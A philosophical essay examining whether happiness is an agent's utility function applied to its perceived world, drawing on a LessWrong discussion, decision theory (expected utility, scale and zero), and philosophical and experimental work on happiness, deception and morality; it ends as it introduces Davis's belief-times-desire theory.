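# Is Happiness an Agent's Utility Function Applied to the World It Perceives?

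## The question, where it was asked, and the words it uses

A person can be happy in the morning and miserable by the evening. Happiness in this sense is a state of mind, and philosophers disagree about which one. According to one proposal, to be happy is to perceive the world as matching what one values. Decision theorists describe what an agent values with a utility function, which gives a number to every way the world could be. In these more exact terms, the proposal is that an agent's happiness is its utility function applied to the world it perceives, which may differ from the actual world.

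Suppose a woman is waiting to hear how her brother's operation went. The surgeon finishes successfully at two o'clock and phones her at three. By her own standards the world was already better at two, but she becomes happy at three, when she gets the call. If the surgeon had confused two patients and phoned with good news when her brother's operation had gone badly, she would have been just as happy until someone corrected the mistake. Her happiness seems to follow the value of the world she believes she is in.

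The proposal is about what happiness consists in, which makes it stronger than the undisputed claim that good news tends to make people happy. Chris Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, separates the question of what happiness is from the questions of what causes it and how to get it. A reader could easily accept the proposal as an answer to one of the last two questions and reject it as an answer to the first.

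### Utility functions

An agent prefers some world-states to others. A world-state is a complete way the world could be, and it specifies every fact, including facts that nobody will ever learn. If the agent's preferences are consistent (it never prefers A to B, B to C and also C to A), one can usually give each world-state a number, with higher numbers for the states the agent prefers. The agent's utility function is the rule that assigns these numbers.

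Suppose the woman would most like her brother to recover and to keep her own job through the month. Her second choice is the state in which he recovers and she loses the job, and far below both is the state in which he dies and she keeps it. The numbers 10, 8 and 0 represent this ranking, and 3, 2 and 1 would too if only the order mattered. The gaps between the numbers matter when she has to choose between gambles. With 10, 8 and 0, she would rather have the second state for certain than accept any gamble between the best state and the worst that gives the best less than an 80 percent chance. Happiness also comes in degrees, so anyone who wants to equate it with utility needs the gaps as well as the order.

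This definition does not restrict what the agent may care about. A utility function can depend on the agent's own feelings, the fate of strangers, or what happens after the agent's death. The number it assigns to a world-state gives that state's place in a ranking and is not itself a feeling. An agent could have such a ranking and feel nothing, so the claim that happiness and utility coincide needs an argument.

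### Which happiness

English speakers use the word "happiness" for two different things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguishes happiness as a state of mind from happiness as a life that goes well for the person leading it. Saying that someone has a happy life in the second sense is a value judgement. For example, Haybron writes that someone who thinks what matters is getting what you want may say that Genghis Khan had a happy life. Someone who thinks a life of evildoing is impoverished, however successful, will deny it. The two could agree about everything that went on in Khan's head. Saying that someone is in a happy state of mind is not a value judgement, so a person can say without contradiction that this kind of happiness is worthless and that only ignoramuses have it.

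The proposal is about happiness as a state of mind. Its utility function covers everything the agent ranks, whether or not the agent benefits. This is broader than the sense in which philosophers use "utility" to mean well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it.

Happiness as a state of mind can be momentary or long-term. The philosopher Wayne Davis drew a distinction along these lines in 1981, which Heathwood adopts with corrections in *Happiness and desire satisfaction* (2022). In Davis's "occurrent" sense, a person is happy if they feel happy, that is, if they are in good spirits. Sparkling eyes and effusive talk about a favourite hobby are good evidence of this. In his "dispositional" sense, a person is happy if they are predominantly happy in the occurrent sense, and good evidence includes robust health and enjoyable work. Davis compares "happy" to "warm", since "It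 is warm in Florida" can describe either today's weather or the climate.

Heathwood argues that what Davis defines there would be better called predominant happiness. A person is predominantly happy over some period if they have had a good bit more occurrent happiness than unhappiness, and have had it for a large enough part of that time. A friend who asks "So, are you happy?" after a long separation is asking about predominant happiness. Heathwood reserves the name dispositional happiness for an underlying tendency to be occurrently happy. A person can have this tendency even while unhappy. Helen, in Heathwood's example, has been miserable lately because of a run of bad luck, but she is still a happy person.

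Occurrent happiness can be very brief. Heathwood cites John Peck, a former marine who lost all four limbs to an improvised explosive device. Peck wrote that when he heard he might receive arm transplants, he was happy for a minute, and then he realised that someone else had died. He had noticed another implication of the same news.

The claim that happiness is utility applied to the perceived world is most naturally read as a claim about occurrent happiness, since an agent's happiness would have to change with what it perceives from moment to moment.

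Haybron describes three main theories of happiness as a state of mind. Hedonists identify happiness with the balance of a person's pleasant over unpleasant experience. Life satisfaction theorists identify it with a favourable attitude towards one's whole life. Emotional state theorists identify it with a person's overall emotional condition, including moods, which makes it roughly the opposite of depression or anxiety. These theorists can disagree about whether someone is happy. Someone in deep distress might keep so busy that most hours pass pleasantly, breaking down in tears only in the odd quiet moment. A hedonist could count that person as happy, but an emotional state theorist would not. A suffering artist might wholeheartedly affirm a mostly painful life, and so could be happy according to a life satisfaction theorist but not a hedonist.

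The proposal about utility concerns the whole world as the agent sees it, not only the agent's own life or feelings, so it is not one of the three. Heathwood complains that the standard list leaves out a fourth family of theories, on which happiness consists in some way in the satisfaction of desire. The proposal is closest to these theories. He also suspects that emotional state theorists and desire theorists are talking past one another because they are describing different phenomena. If he is right, some of the apparent counterexamples to the proposal may only show that "happiness" names more than one thing.

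### A pill for the joy of discovery

The version of the proposal that mentions utility functions comes from the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), now on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality that he founded. The post begins with a conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery with a simulation of it. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky replied that, in that case, he would make sure never to take them.

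Yudkowsky argues against the view that all human desires reduce to a desire for happiness, one's own or other people's. He grants that people tend to do what makes them happy. But he argues that the reduction succeeds only if happiness is the only consequence anyone cares about for its own sake. It would fail even if happiness were the most important consequence in every decision. When he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a post, he values the relief, but it does not follow that relief was his only reason or his main one.

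He also sees no value as an end in things that nobody experiences, such as a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room with nobody to see them. Full value seems to him to require both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. The same goes for his other examples. He would not enter a holodeck, the simulated-reality room from *Star Trek*, even if he could afterwards take a pill to forget that he had done so. The pill matters because, without it, one could reply that he objects to the unpleasant knowledge of living in a simulation, which is another subjective state. Since the pill removes that knowledge, his objection has to be to the simulation itself.

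One commenter recognised the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences they liked, and observed that Yudkowsky and Nozick reach the same conclusion. Another thought the post confused whether people aim only at their own happiness, which is a question about motivation, with whether happiness is the only thing that makes a life go well for the person living it, which is a question about value. On this commenter's view, somebody could fight to avoid the pill and still have a better life if another person slipped it into their drink.

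Neither of those questions is about what happiness is. Put in terms of utility functions, Yudkowsky concludes that his own depends on facts outside anyone's head, so one cannot rebuild his values out of happiness. One might still be able to build happiness out of values, perhaps using only what a person cares about and how they believe things stand.

### Hedons and utilons

The commenters who arrived at this possibility used two pieces of local jargon. A "hedon" is a unit of pleasure. *Hedon* (2012), a short wiki entry by diotimajsh and steven0461, describes it as an abstract unit with no standard metric. In the entry's example, an ice cream cone might yield 3 hedons and solving a hard logic puzzle might yield 15, minus perhaps 20 for the frustration along the way. A "utilon" is a unit of value as measured by the agent's utility function. In these terms, Yudkowsky's thesis is that not all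 utilons are reducible to hedons.

One reader found this claim baffling from the start. As far as the reader could tell, "state A makes me happier than state B" and "I value A more than B" mean the same thing. The reader had recently argued the point with a classmate, who did not enjoy his job but went to it anyway because he had a son to support. The classmate took this as proof that his choices did not rest on happiness. The reader replied that the job alone might make him unhappy, but that he was happier with the job and a son who eats than with no job and a son who starves. On reflection, the reader amended this to say that a choice must depend on the happiness of anticipating an option, since the happiness that results from it comes too late to affect the choice.

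In another, deliberately extreme example, the reader would probably choose their own death over a year of intense agony for every other mind in existence. They expected no happiness after death, but considering a universe without the agony made them happier than considering one with it. The reader held that this is what it means to value other minds above one's own survival. They were now using "happiness" broadly, and had begun to wonder whether other people used the word the same way.

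Another commenter answered by comparing two world-states. In the first, a person important to you dies. In the second, the person lives, but someone alters your brain so that it seems to you that they died. You suffer equally in both, so the hedons are equal. If you value that person's life, the second has more utilons.

The reader did not concede at once. The two outcomes still looked identical to them, and differed only if someone offered a choice between the two, because the thought of the friend living would then be the happier one. This reply has some force, since anyone comparing the cases from outside knows whether the friend is alive in each, and the better world is also happier to think about. But the example is about the happiness of the person with the altered brain, who cannot see the cases from outside.

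The general point behind the case settled the matter. Talk of value implies that some things make the world better by my standards whether or not I am aware of them. If such a thing is added to the world without affecting me, the world improves but my happiness doesn't change, because I can become happier only if something in me changes. The hour when the woman's brother was safe but the telephone had not yet rung is an example. One participant in the thread used LessWrong's usual metaphor, in which the map is beliefs and the territory is reality, to say that utilons are where the utility function meets the territory and hedons are where it meets the map.

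The reader accepted the argument. They had been defining happiness as a match between the real world and a person's utility function, and they now put "my perception of reality" in place of the real world. The reader added that this should have been the definition from the beginning.

The new definition can handle the case of the friend and the altered brain. In both world-states you perceive a world in which your friend is dead, so you are equally unhappy, while the utility function applied to the world-states themselves still ranks the one with the living friend higher. Stock might have meant either of two pills. If the pill makes people believe that they have discovered something, the definition predicts their joy. It would not predict the joy if the pill supplied it without the belief, because the person would perceive a world in which they had discovered nothing. One commenter doubted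 that anyone could make this second pill work for long, since the person would look for their accomplishment and find none.

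## What the identity says when written out

The commenter who had won the reader over still had doubts about the new definition, and wrote it out in symbols to be sure of what it meant. Let F be the agent's utility function, O(W) the world that the agent perceives when the real state is W, and H the happiness function, which takes a perceived world and gives how happy the agent is. The definition becomes an identity:

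H(O(W)) = F(O(W))

F also applies to the real world, and F(W) is how good things actually are by the agent's standards. For the woman waiting to hear about her brother, F(W) went up at two o'clock and F(O(W)) went up at three.

Let W + X be the world W with some change X added. The commenter inferred from the identity that if F(W + X) > F(W), then becoming aware of X should make the agent happier, so H(O(W + X)) > H(O(W)). The reader accepted this. Anyone who thinks that X would improve the world but that being aware of it would make them less happy must be wrong about one or the other.

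Besides the identity, though, the consequence assumes that when the world improves and the agent notices, the agent's picture of the world improves too. The commenter pointed out that this does not hold for every F and O. Suppose a woman's friends are planning a surprise party. She would think the world better for it, but she might be sorry to find out, because that would spoil the surprise. This is consistent with the identity, since she now perceives a world with a spoiled surprise and ranks it lower. A counterexample would require her to become less happy while perceiving a world she ranks higher. Her values would also have to stay the same, because otherwise a comparison of before and after would involve two different utility functions.

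### A value for an uncertain world

The right-hand side of the formula has no meaning as it stands, because F assigns numbers to complete world-states and nobody's picture of the world is complete. An agent who is unsure whether a friend is alive thinks several worlds are possible and gives each some probability, rather than perceiving a single world.

The usual repair is to take an expectation. For each world-state w that the agent considers possible, multiply its value F(w) by the probability p(w) that the agent gives it, and add up the results:

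F(O(W)) = Σ p(w) F(w)

Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to a world in which the friend is alive and −10 to one in which the friend is dead. The friend is dead, but the agent is 90 percent sure the friend is alive. The real world scores −10, and the perceived world scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. According to the identity, the agent's happiness is 8, compared with 10 if the agent were certain the friend was alive.

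Oesterheld (2018), in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, gives a formula of this kind for an agent that is a physical object:

H = Σ P(u | a) E[u(h) | a]

Here, a is the agent's physical state, including the brain, and h is the whole history of the world. An observer cannot be certain which utility function a physical object has, so the formula sums over every candidate u, weighting each by its probability given a. Each weight is multiplied by the value one would expect h to have according to u, given everything a encodes. In Oesterheld's example, Anna's main goal in life is to preserve the environment. She has read books and statistics about it, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her memories carry traces of all this. If the state of the environment, judged from those memories, is bad, then Anna is unhappy according to the formula.

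Oesterheld also explains that this goes wrong because a brain encodes far more than its owner can work out from it, and because people misjudge even the evidence they know about. Suppose Bob knows the accident rate for his region, which implies a 0.01 percent chance that he will die in a car crash in the next year. He thinks he drives better than average and puts the chance at 0.0001 percent, so he is happier than the formula predicts. The probabilities in the expectation therefore have to be the ones the agent actually holds, even if the agent's evidence doesn't support them.

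Happiness may not follow an expectation. Heathwood doubts that being 51 percent confident that your team won would make you any happier, and tentatively requires outright belief instead. If being 90 percent sure counts as outright belief, the agent with the missing friend scores 10 instead of 8, and the score no longer reflects the worry. I expect most people in that position would worry, so the expectation does better here. It does worse when the chances are even, because the score is then 0, halfway between the joy of one outcome and the grief of the other, and few people waiting for such news would describe themselves that way.

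### Scale and zero

Reading 0 as neutral was a mistake, because nothing in the agent's preferences makes 0 neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why. The numbers 10, 8 and 0 represented the gambles that the woman with the sick brother would accept, but 6, 5 and 1 represent the same gambles just as well. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed this way of measuring utility in the 1940s, showed that preferences over gambles that meet certain conditions fix a utility function except for its unit and zero. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every value, gives a function that represents the same preferences.

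Subtracting 9 from every value in the friend example makes a world with the friend alive worth 1 and a world with the friend dead worth −19. The perceived world then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−19) = −1. The agent has the same beliefs and would make the same choices, but its score has dropped from 8, which reads as happy, to −1, which reads as unhappy. According to the encyclopedia, there is "no such thing as the absolute utility of an option" without further assumptions. The same ranking fits both someone whose options run from "living hell to a dream come true" and someone whose options run from "bad to quite bad".

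Preferences do determine the relative sizes of changes in the score. On both scales, the score rises by 2 if a phone call makes the agent certain that the friend is alive, and falls by 18 if the caller reports the death. Changing the unit changes both numbers, but the fall is always nine times the rise. The identity therefore implies how much each call should change the agent's happiness relative to the other, but not whether the agent is happy to begin with.

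Happiness does seem to have a zero. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from "experienced utility", how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. They compare experienced utility to felt temperature, which has a neutral point between hot and cold, and they treat the neutral point between pleasure and distress as a natural zero.

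A defender of the identity could use this zero by finding a moment when the agent feels neither happy nor unhappy and choosing the constant so that the perceived world scores 0 at that moment. A second moment fixes the unit. The identity then has testable implications for every other moment, just as a thermometer marked at freezing and boiling can measure the temperature of bathwater. But the neutral point may move. Kahneman and his co-authors describe a demonstration in which someone puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other. Eventually both hands feel alike, neither hot nor cold. If happiness adapts in the same way, a zero that was right when it was set could be wrong a few months later.

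Another way to get a zero is to start from desire and aversion. Feldman (2007), in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, describes Wayne Davis's theory, which multiplies belief by desire and measures desire on a scale where aversion is negative. Heathwood also has a neutral state, which usually occurs because there is nothing the person is happy or unhappy about. This works, but it adds a fact about the agent's psychology that a preference ranking leaves out. For example, someone choosing between two operations may dread both, but the ranking shows only which one they prefer.

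The missing unit causes more trouble when we compare people. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, imagines that everyone has a "utility mole" on the forehead that turns bluer as its owner becomes more satisfied. Mine turns cobalt blue when I receive $500, and yours turns the same colour when you receive $500,000. Piper argues that the matching colours would not show that we were equally satisfied. Kahneman and his co-authors are more hopeful about comparing momentary feelings. An observer watched 53 patients undergo a colonoscopy and estimated their discomfort every minute. The average of the worst estimate and the final one correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings of the procedure. Kahneman and his co-authors take this as a sign that people share a common scale. Piper could answer that two patients who both choose 7 may still feel different amounts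 of pain. But if people do share a scale, facts about happiness include comparisons between people that facts about preferences do not, and a defender of the identity has to base those comparisons on something other than preferences.

### Moments and histories

Many things people value take time. A parent may value having brought up a child, and would not think it just as good if a grown child had simply appeared. So F often has to rank whole histories of the world, as it does in Oesterheld's formula, whereas an agent is happy at a particular moment.

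Suppose a man has a toothache on Monday and is certain that a dentist will cure it on Tuesday, and everything goes as he expected. On Wednesday he believes in exactly the same history of the world as he did on Monday, including one painful Monday, so F has the same value. According to the identity, he is therefore exactly as happy as he was with the toothache. If an agent's values stay fixed and it revises its beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability, today's expectation equals the average of the expectations it might have tomorrow. Under the identity, such an agent could never expect to be happier tomorrow than today. But people often expect to be happier later, and the man with the toothache was right to expect it.

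A defender could repair the identity by using a separate function for each moment, which values how things stand at that moment. But a ranking of histories does not determine these functions. Someone may highly value a history in which they finish a novel after three years of work, whether the value falls on the last day or is spread over all three years. So the defender also has to explain which parts of a valued history count towards happiness at a given moment.

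### What the agent has in mind

People think about very few of their beliefs at any one time. As Davis uses the word "believe", he has believed for decades that 2 + 2 = 4, although he rarely thinks about it, and people keep their beliefs while asleep or in a coma. If the perceived world includes everything the agent believes, then the agent who is 90 percent sure that the friend is alive has a happiness of 8 even in dreamless sleep, which cannot be right for occurrent happiness.

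Oesterheld encounters the same difficulty with a lottery win. It should delight the winner at first and matter much less once the winner is used to being rich, but the belief "I am rich" is as strong in the second year as in the first week. One of Oesterheld's suggestions is to give more weight to the beliefs the agent is currently contemplating. Davis counts only what the person is thinking at the moment, and Heathwood makes a similar restriction. This fits the case of John Peck, who was happy about his possible arm transplants until he thought about the donor, though he presumably knew all along that there would be one.

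The restriction creates a problem because F applies to complete worlds, and "I may be getting new arms" does not describe a complete world. One could add up separate values for each thought, but if a person thinks of the same good fortune under five descriptions, it may be counted five times. Or one could fill in the rest of the world with a default, such as whatever the agent normally takes for granted. The result would then depend on the agent's values and beliefs and also on the default, which the utility function does not supply.

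### Five strengths of the claim

Someone who accepts all these repairs still has to decide what the equals sign means. From strongest to weakest, it could express a definition of the word "happy", an identity between two states, a match that holds necessarily, a shared ordering, or a correlation that usually holds. Evidence against a weaker claim generally counts against the stronger ones too.

The reader in the thread offered a definition, and so did Davis, as Feldman presents him. Ordinary speech is the test of a definition. If a competent speaker says, "Everything is going the way I want, and I'm still not happy," and listeners feel sorry for the speaker instead of suspecting a misunderstanding of the word, then "happy" does not mean what the definition requires. Usage can't count against a stipulated meaning, but nobody learns anything from the stipulation about the state people already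 called happiness.

Being happy and perceiving a highly valued world could still be the same state, even if the meanings of the words don't show it. Water is H₂O, although nobody could have found that out from the meaning of "water". Heathwood's question about what happiness consists in concerns this kind of identity. Any real difference between the two, including a difference in what causes them, would refute the identity. If the woman's evaluation of the surgeon's news causes her happiness, then the evaluation and the happiness are different states, because nothing causes itself.

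Two different things can match in every possible case. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, even though a side is not an angle. Happiness and utility might likewise agree in every possible agent, even if happiness is a feeling and utility is an evaluation. A single possible agent in whom they differ would show that they don't, even if no such agent exists. One example, if such a being is possible, is a being that ranks world-states, has beliefs about which one it is in, and feels nothing.

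Under the claim about ordering, a person is happier in one perceived world than in another exactly when they rank it higher. Happiness then needs no zero or unit, and it might rise more and more slowly as utility increases. But ranking uncertain worlds still requires utilities whose sizes matter as well as their order. For example, an even chance of 2 or 4 has an average utility of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 from an even chance of 0 or 5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now ranks above the first.

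A single real person would refute the claim about ordering if, with their values unchanged, they were less happy in the perceived world they rank higher. To show this, a psychologist would have to measure values and happiness separately, perhaps using choices for one and reports or facial expressions for the other. Otherwise, a reader could dismiss any case by replying that the person must be mistaken about their values or their happiness. Both measurements must also be of the same moment. Kahneman and colleagues describe a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so every morning he is indifferent between them. His choices don't track his pain, but the ordering may still hold, because he perceives no difference between the toasters when he chooses, and when the shock comes he perceives a world that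 he presumably ranks lower.

The claim that people are usually happier when they think things are going well is much harder to refute, since it allows for exceptions. Researchers would have to follow many people's values, beliefs and moods and find little or no such correlation, which hardly anyone expects. Even a very strong correlation wouldn't show whether people are happy because the world looks good to them or the other way around.

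## The argument for the identity, premise by premise

The commenter who wrote out the identity saw no reason to believe it. It might be true, but F(O(W)) might equally turn out to match all sorts of other things. The reader's replies amount to an argument with three premises:

1. Only what an agent perceives can affect its happiness.
2. An agent cannot judge that a change would improve the world without becoming happier on learning of it.
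3. If nobody could tell two things apart in any possible situation, they are the same thing.

Premise 1 lets us write happiness as H(O(W)), which means the real world affects happiness only through the agent's picture of it. If premise 2 is also true, H rises whenever F does. Premise 3 is supposed to get us from this agreement to the claim that H and F are identical.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the identity, because premise 2 covers only the direction of a change in happiness, not its size. An agent whose happiness was always the square root of its utility would satisfy premise 2, but measuring both would show that they differ. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that happiness rises by as much as the agent thinks the world has improved.

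### Happiness and experience

Premise 1 is false if it is a claim about causes, because someone who drinks strong coffee believing it is decaffeinated may still cheer up. The premise has to be a claim about what happiness consists in, and Heathwood defends one. Occurrent happiness is something a person experiences, so a person cannot become happy during a period in which nothing in their experience changes.

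Several philosophers who connect happiness with desire have held views that conflict with this. V. J. McGill described happiness as a lasting state in which the ratio of satisfied desires to desires is as high as possible. Diane Jeske holds that actual desire satisfaction, wanting something that is in fact the case, is enough for happiness. On either view, the woman waiting for news of her brother could have become happier at two o'clock, when the surgeon finished, although she remained just as anxious for the next hour.

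Steven Luper adds the condition that a happy person must appreciate that their desires are satisfied. On his theory, the woman is not happy about her brother's recovery until the phone call at three. But suppose her brother dies of a complication at half past three and nobody tells her until the evening. Her desire is no longer satisfied, so she stops being happy about his recovery at half past three, although nothing has changed in her mind. Heathwood rejects the theory for this reason. He notes that Luper would probably reply that happiness, in his sense, need not be felt. Heathwood doubts that ordinary people have any such notion, and in any case it could not be occurrent happiness.

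I think Heathwood is right about this, though much of the argument comes from the meaning of "occurrent". It also supports less than premise 1 requires. Experience includes aches, tiredness and the lift from the coffee, as well as the agent's view of the world. A defender of the identity could count these feelings as part of the perceived world, but happiness is also one of the agent's feelings, so it would then be an input to the function that is supposed to output it.

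### Happiness that rests on a mistake

Some philosophers deny that a deceived person can be happy. *The Good in Happiness* (Phillips, Nyholm and Liao, 2014) describes an example from Richard Kraut. A man wants above all to be loved and admired by his friends. They do not love or admire him, but they find out what he wants and conspire to make him believe that they do. He is delighted and feels satisfied with his life, but according to Kraut he is not happy.

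Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, considers what happens when such a person finds out. If you learned that your achievements, or other people's feelings about you, were an elaborate deception, you would probably be hurt and angry. Sumner sees no way to explain this except that you cared how things were as well as how they seemed. This is a good argument about what people value. F(W) was lower than F(O(W)) all along, and the person gets angry when they find out. But the argument doesn't show that the person was unhappy before the discovery. If they had been, the discovery would be less of a blow.

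Sumner writes about welfare, or well-being. The classical utilitarians (Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick) assumed that welfare and happiness were the same, so an objection to their account of one also applied to their account of the other. Sumner tentatively suggests rescuing them by making enjoyment depend on the world. To enjoy a game of tennis, a person would have to be playing tennis, not floating in a tank with the impression of playing. But the person in the tank could be in equally good spirits, so this would not work as a theory of occurrent happiness.

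In a 1996 book, Sumner placed the requirement on welfare rather than on happiness. He argued that welfare consists in authentic happiness, the happiness of someone who is informed about their life and whose values are their own. Happiness that rests on a falsehood can then be deficient and still be happiness. Phillips and colleagues accordingly list Sumner's theory among those that treat happiness as a matter of psychological states. Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, likewise treats authentic happiness as part of well-being. On these views, Kraut's man can be happy while his life goes less well than he thinks. The identity implies the same about him, except that his utility function may cover much more than his own welfare.

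Ordinary speakers seem to separate the two in the same way. Joshua Knobe's blog post *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* describes a survey in which Haybron asked about a deluded man who thought his life was going well when it was going catastrophically. People said he was happy but lacked well-being. In a later series of studies, Kneer and Haybron (*Happiness and well-being*, 2024) found that for about two thirds of participants, conditions outside a person's mind made no difference to whether they called the person "happy". Such conditions mattered considerably more to whether participants thought someone had a "good life".

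### Whether wicked people can be happy

Philosophers have been more reluctant to call wrongdoers happy than to call deluded people happy. Philippa Foot denied that a Nazi who had overseen a death camp and escaped to Brazil could truly be happy. Feldman replied to this tradition that only philosophers, and people whose linguistic instincts philosophers have "perverted", use "happy" as a value judgement. If Foot's usage is the ordinary one, premise 1 fails for the ordinary word, because whether someone is happy would depend partly on whether their life is good, regardless of what they perceive.

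Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe (2011), in *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, tested this with a character called Maria, who enjoys her days and wouldn't rather be doing anything else. Some participants read that she had a loving family and meaningful projects, and others read that she cared only about parties and social status. The second group agreed much less that she was happy. In versions where Maria felt terrible all the time, her way of life made no significant difference to whether people called her unhappy.

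*True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) followed this up with five studies. In one story, a nurse called Sarah feels good almost every day, rarely feels bad and is highly satisfied with her life. Participants read either that she gives sick children vitamins or that she poisons them. The researchers excluded anyone who did not accept the description of the character's feelings. The remaining participants rated how much they agreed that the character was happy, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.34 for good characters and 5.44 for bad ones. The gap was about as large when people rated both versions side by side, and happiness researchers showed it too.

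Two results count against the idea that these ratings simply reflect a reluctance to credit bad people with something good. In one study, the researchers showed some participants a short lecture about research linking happiness to selfishness and poor health. The lecture lowered their opinion of happiness but did not shrink the moral gap. In another study, people rated a violent white supremacist as happier than a shallow liar (5.74 against 5.23), which is hard to explain if they were withholding happiness from people they disliked.

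Another possibility was that participants secretly doubted that wicked people feel good. But when asked whether the character "feels good", they gave good and bad characters almost identical ratings, 6.60 and 6.57. The last study compared morality with ordinary advantages such as money and a comfortable job. It gave these average ratings for "happy":

| Life described | Feelings not mentioned | Feelings described as good |
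|---|---|---|
| Morally good | 4.65 | 6.29 |
| Morally bad | 2.20 | 4.93 |
| Comfortable | 5.76 | 6.49 |
| Poor or unpleasant | 2.57 | 6.20 |

Once participants knew that a poor person felt good, poverty hardly mattered, which suggests that they had treated it only as evidence of how the person felt. Wickedness still mattered, and Phillips and his co-authors conclude that moral value is one of the criteria for the ordinary concept of happiness. They do not think psychologists should change their definition to match, any more than economists should redefine "preference" to suit everyday speech.

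Participants disagreed in ways the averages don't show. In *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) went back to the data from people who had rated both versions and found that 67 percent had given the good and bad characters the same rating. About 80 percent did so for the nurse, but only 50 percent did for an uncle who either reads to his niece or rapes her. Participants who rated the two versions of the uncle differently often explained that the abusive one must be sick or deluded. Others doubted that a janitor who stole from students was happy, because he spent the money on alcohol.

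Kneer and Haybron therefore wrote stories about wrongdoing that the character's own society approved of. One was about Simon, a slave owner in the American South of the early 1800s, who is cheerful and sleeps well, and another was about a warrior who tortures captives from outside his tribe. Each of the 164 participants compared one of these men with a decent man who was equally content. About four in five rated the two as equally happy, and the wicked men averaged close to 6 out of 7. Kneer and Haybron found much the same among 283 Americans in *The folk concept of the good life* (2024). The men's morals had a small effect on ratings of how "happy" they were, due to about a quarter of the participants, and a large effect on ratings of whether they led "a good life".

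The suspicion of hidden misery probably explains part of the original result, but not all of it. In the 2023 study, Kneer and Haybron also asked people directly what they mean by calling someone happy, and about one in five chose the answer that the person has a positive state of mind and is morally good. So no single definition of "happy" will suit every English speaker. Premise 1 can still be true of the state that most speakers use the word for, and the participants who thought Sarah felt good agreed that she was in something like that state, whatever they called it.

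### Imagining otherwise

The reader defended premise 2 mainly on the grounds that they could not imagine an exception. The commenter had reported changing their mind about whether something made the world better while remaining just as happy to see it. The reader believed the commenter was sincere but could not imagine having such an experience. For the reader, if something came to seem less valuable, seeing it had to make them less happy.

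The reader might be unable to imagine an exception because of what they mean by "happiness". If they use the word for perceiving a world one values, an exception is as unimaginable as a married bachelor, but we can't conclude anything from that about the feeling the commenter was describing. The two of them eventually agreed that they were probably using the word for different things. The commenter meant an experience, and could not describe it more exactly without listing synonyms.

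Or the reader might mean the same feeling as everyone else, but have a mind in which that feeling always follows value. Some people cannot form mental images, and grow up assuming that "picture it in your mind" is a figure of speech. They may find it very hard to imagine what other people are doing when they picture something. That difficulty is a fact about their own minds, and the reader's could be too.

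People's judgments about the happiness of others may have the same problem. Knobe's post also describes a study by Sven Nyholm, in which participants read about a doctor who often found his work upsetting but deeply fulfilling. They called him happy if he worked in an African field hospital but not if he worked in a Nazi death camp. One commenter on the post suggested that participants could not imagine enjoying such work and had projected their own feelings onto the doctor. Another proposed testing this with a man who loves a harmless but bizarre activity, such as peeling paint off walls. If people also hesitated to call him happy, their hesitation would have little to do with morality.

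The reader's other defence was that anyone who reports an exception must be mistaken about their values or their happiness. People sometimes are mistaken about both, as the commenter admitted. But the reader's confidence that happiness always matches values also rests on introspection, so if introspection is too unreliable for the commenter's report to count against premise 2, the reader's own experience can't count in its favour.

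### Quantities that always agree

Suppose premise 2 is true without exception, and happiness and utility agree in amount as well as direction. The reader asked whether it wouldn't then make sense to call them the same thing. The commenter agreed that two things deserve the same label if they are indistinguishable in principle, and doubted only that happiness and utility are.

The commenter conceded too much. A triangle's sides are equal exactly when its angles are, but sides and angles are different things. Likewise, if happiness and utility always agreed, H(O(W)) = F(O(W)) would be true as an equation between numbers, but the feeling and the evaluation those numbers measure could still be different.

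Philosophers face a similar question when two theories agree about every case. Heathwood suspects that the best version of Feldman's theory, on which being happy is a matter of taking pleasure in things, would be equivalent to his own theory about desire. But he thinks his own would be the more fundamental truth, because he takes desire to be more fundamental than that kind of pleasure. Someone who accepted a perfect match between happiness and utility could likewise ask whether people are happy because they value the world they perceive, or value it because it makes them happy, but if we accepted Premise 3 we would stop before asking this.

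The reader also could not say that the two agree in every possible situation, because they had only one mind to examine. Suppose someone has always been exactly as irritable as they were hungry. They could not separate hunger from irritability by noticing when each occurred, but they would still be wrong to define "hungry" as "irritable", since other people are sometimes hungry and cheerful.

If happiness depends on experience and premise 2 is only usually true, people will generally be happier when they perceive a world they rank higher. This tendency can explain why the woman became happy when the phone rang and not when the surgeon finished. But premise 3 requires a link without exceptions, because a single exception would let one tell happiness and utility apart. To get such a link, a defender could try the narrower claim that happiness follows only some of an agent's preferences, such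 as desires for things the agent feels drawn to.

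## Happiness as belief multiplied by desire

In *A Theory of Happiness* (1981), Wayne Davis proposed a theory of this narrower kind, in which how happy people are depends on what they are thinking about, how firmly they believe it and how much they want it. Davis did not write about utility functions, but under certain assumptions his formula gives the expected value of one. Of the theories philosophers have worked out in detail, his is the closest to the identity, and several of the objections to it also apply to the identity.

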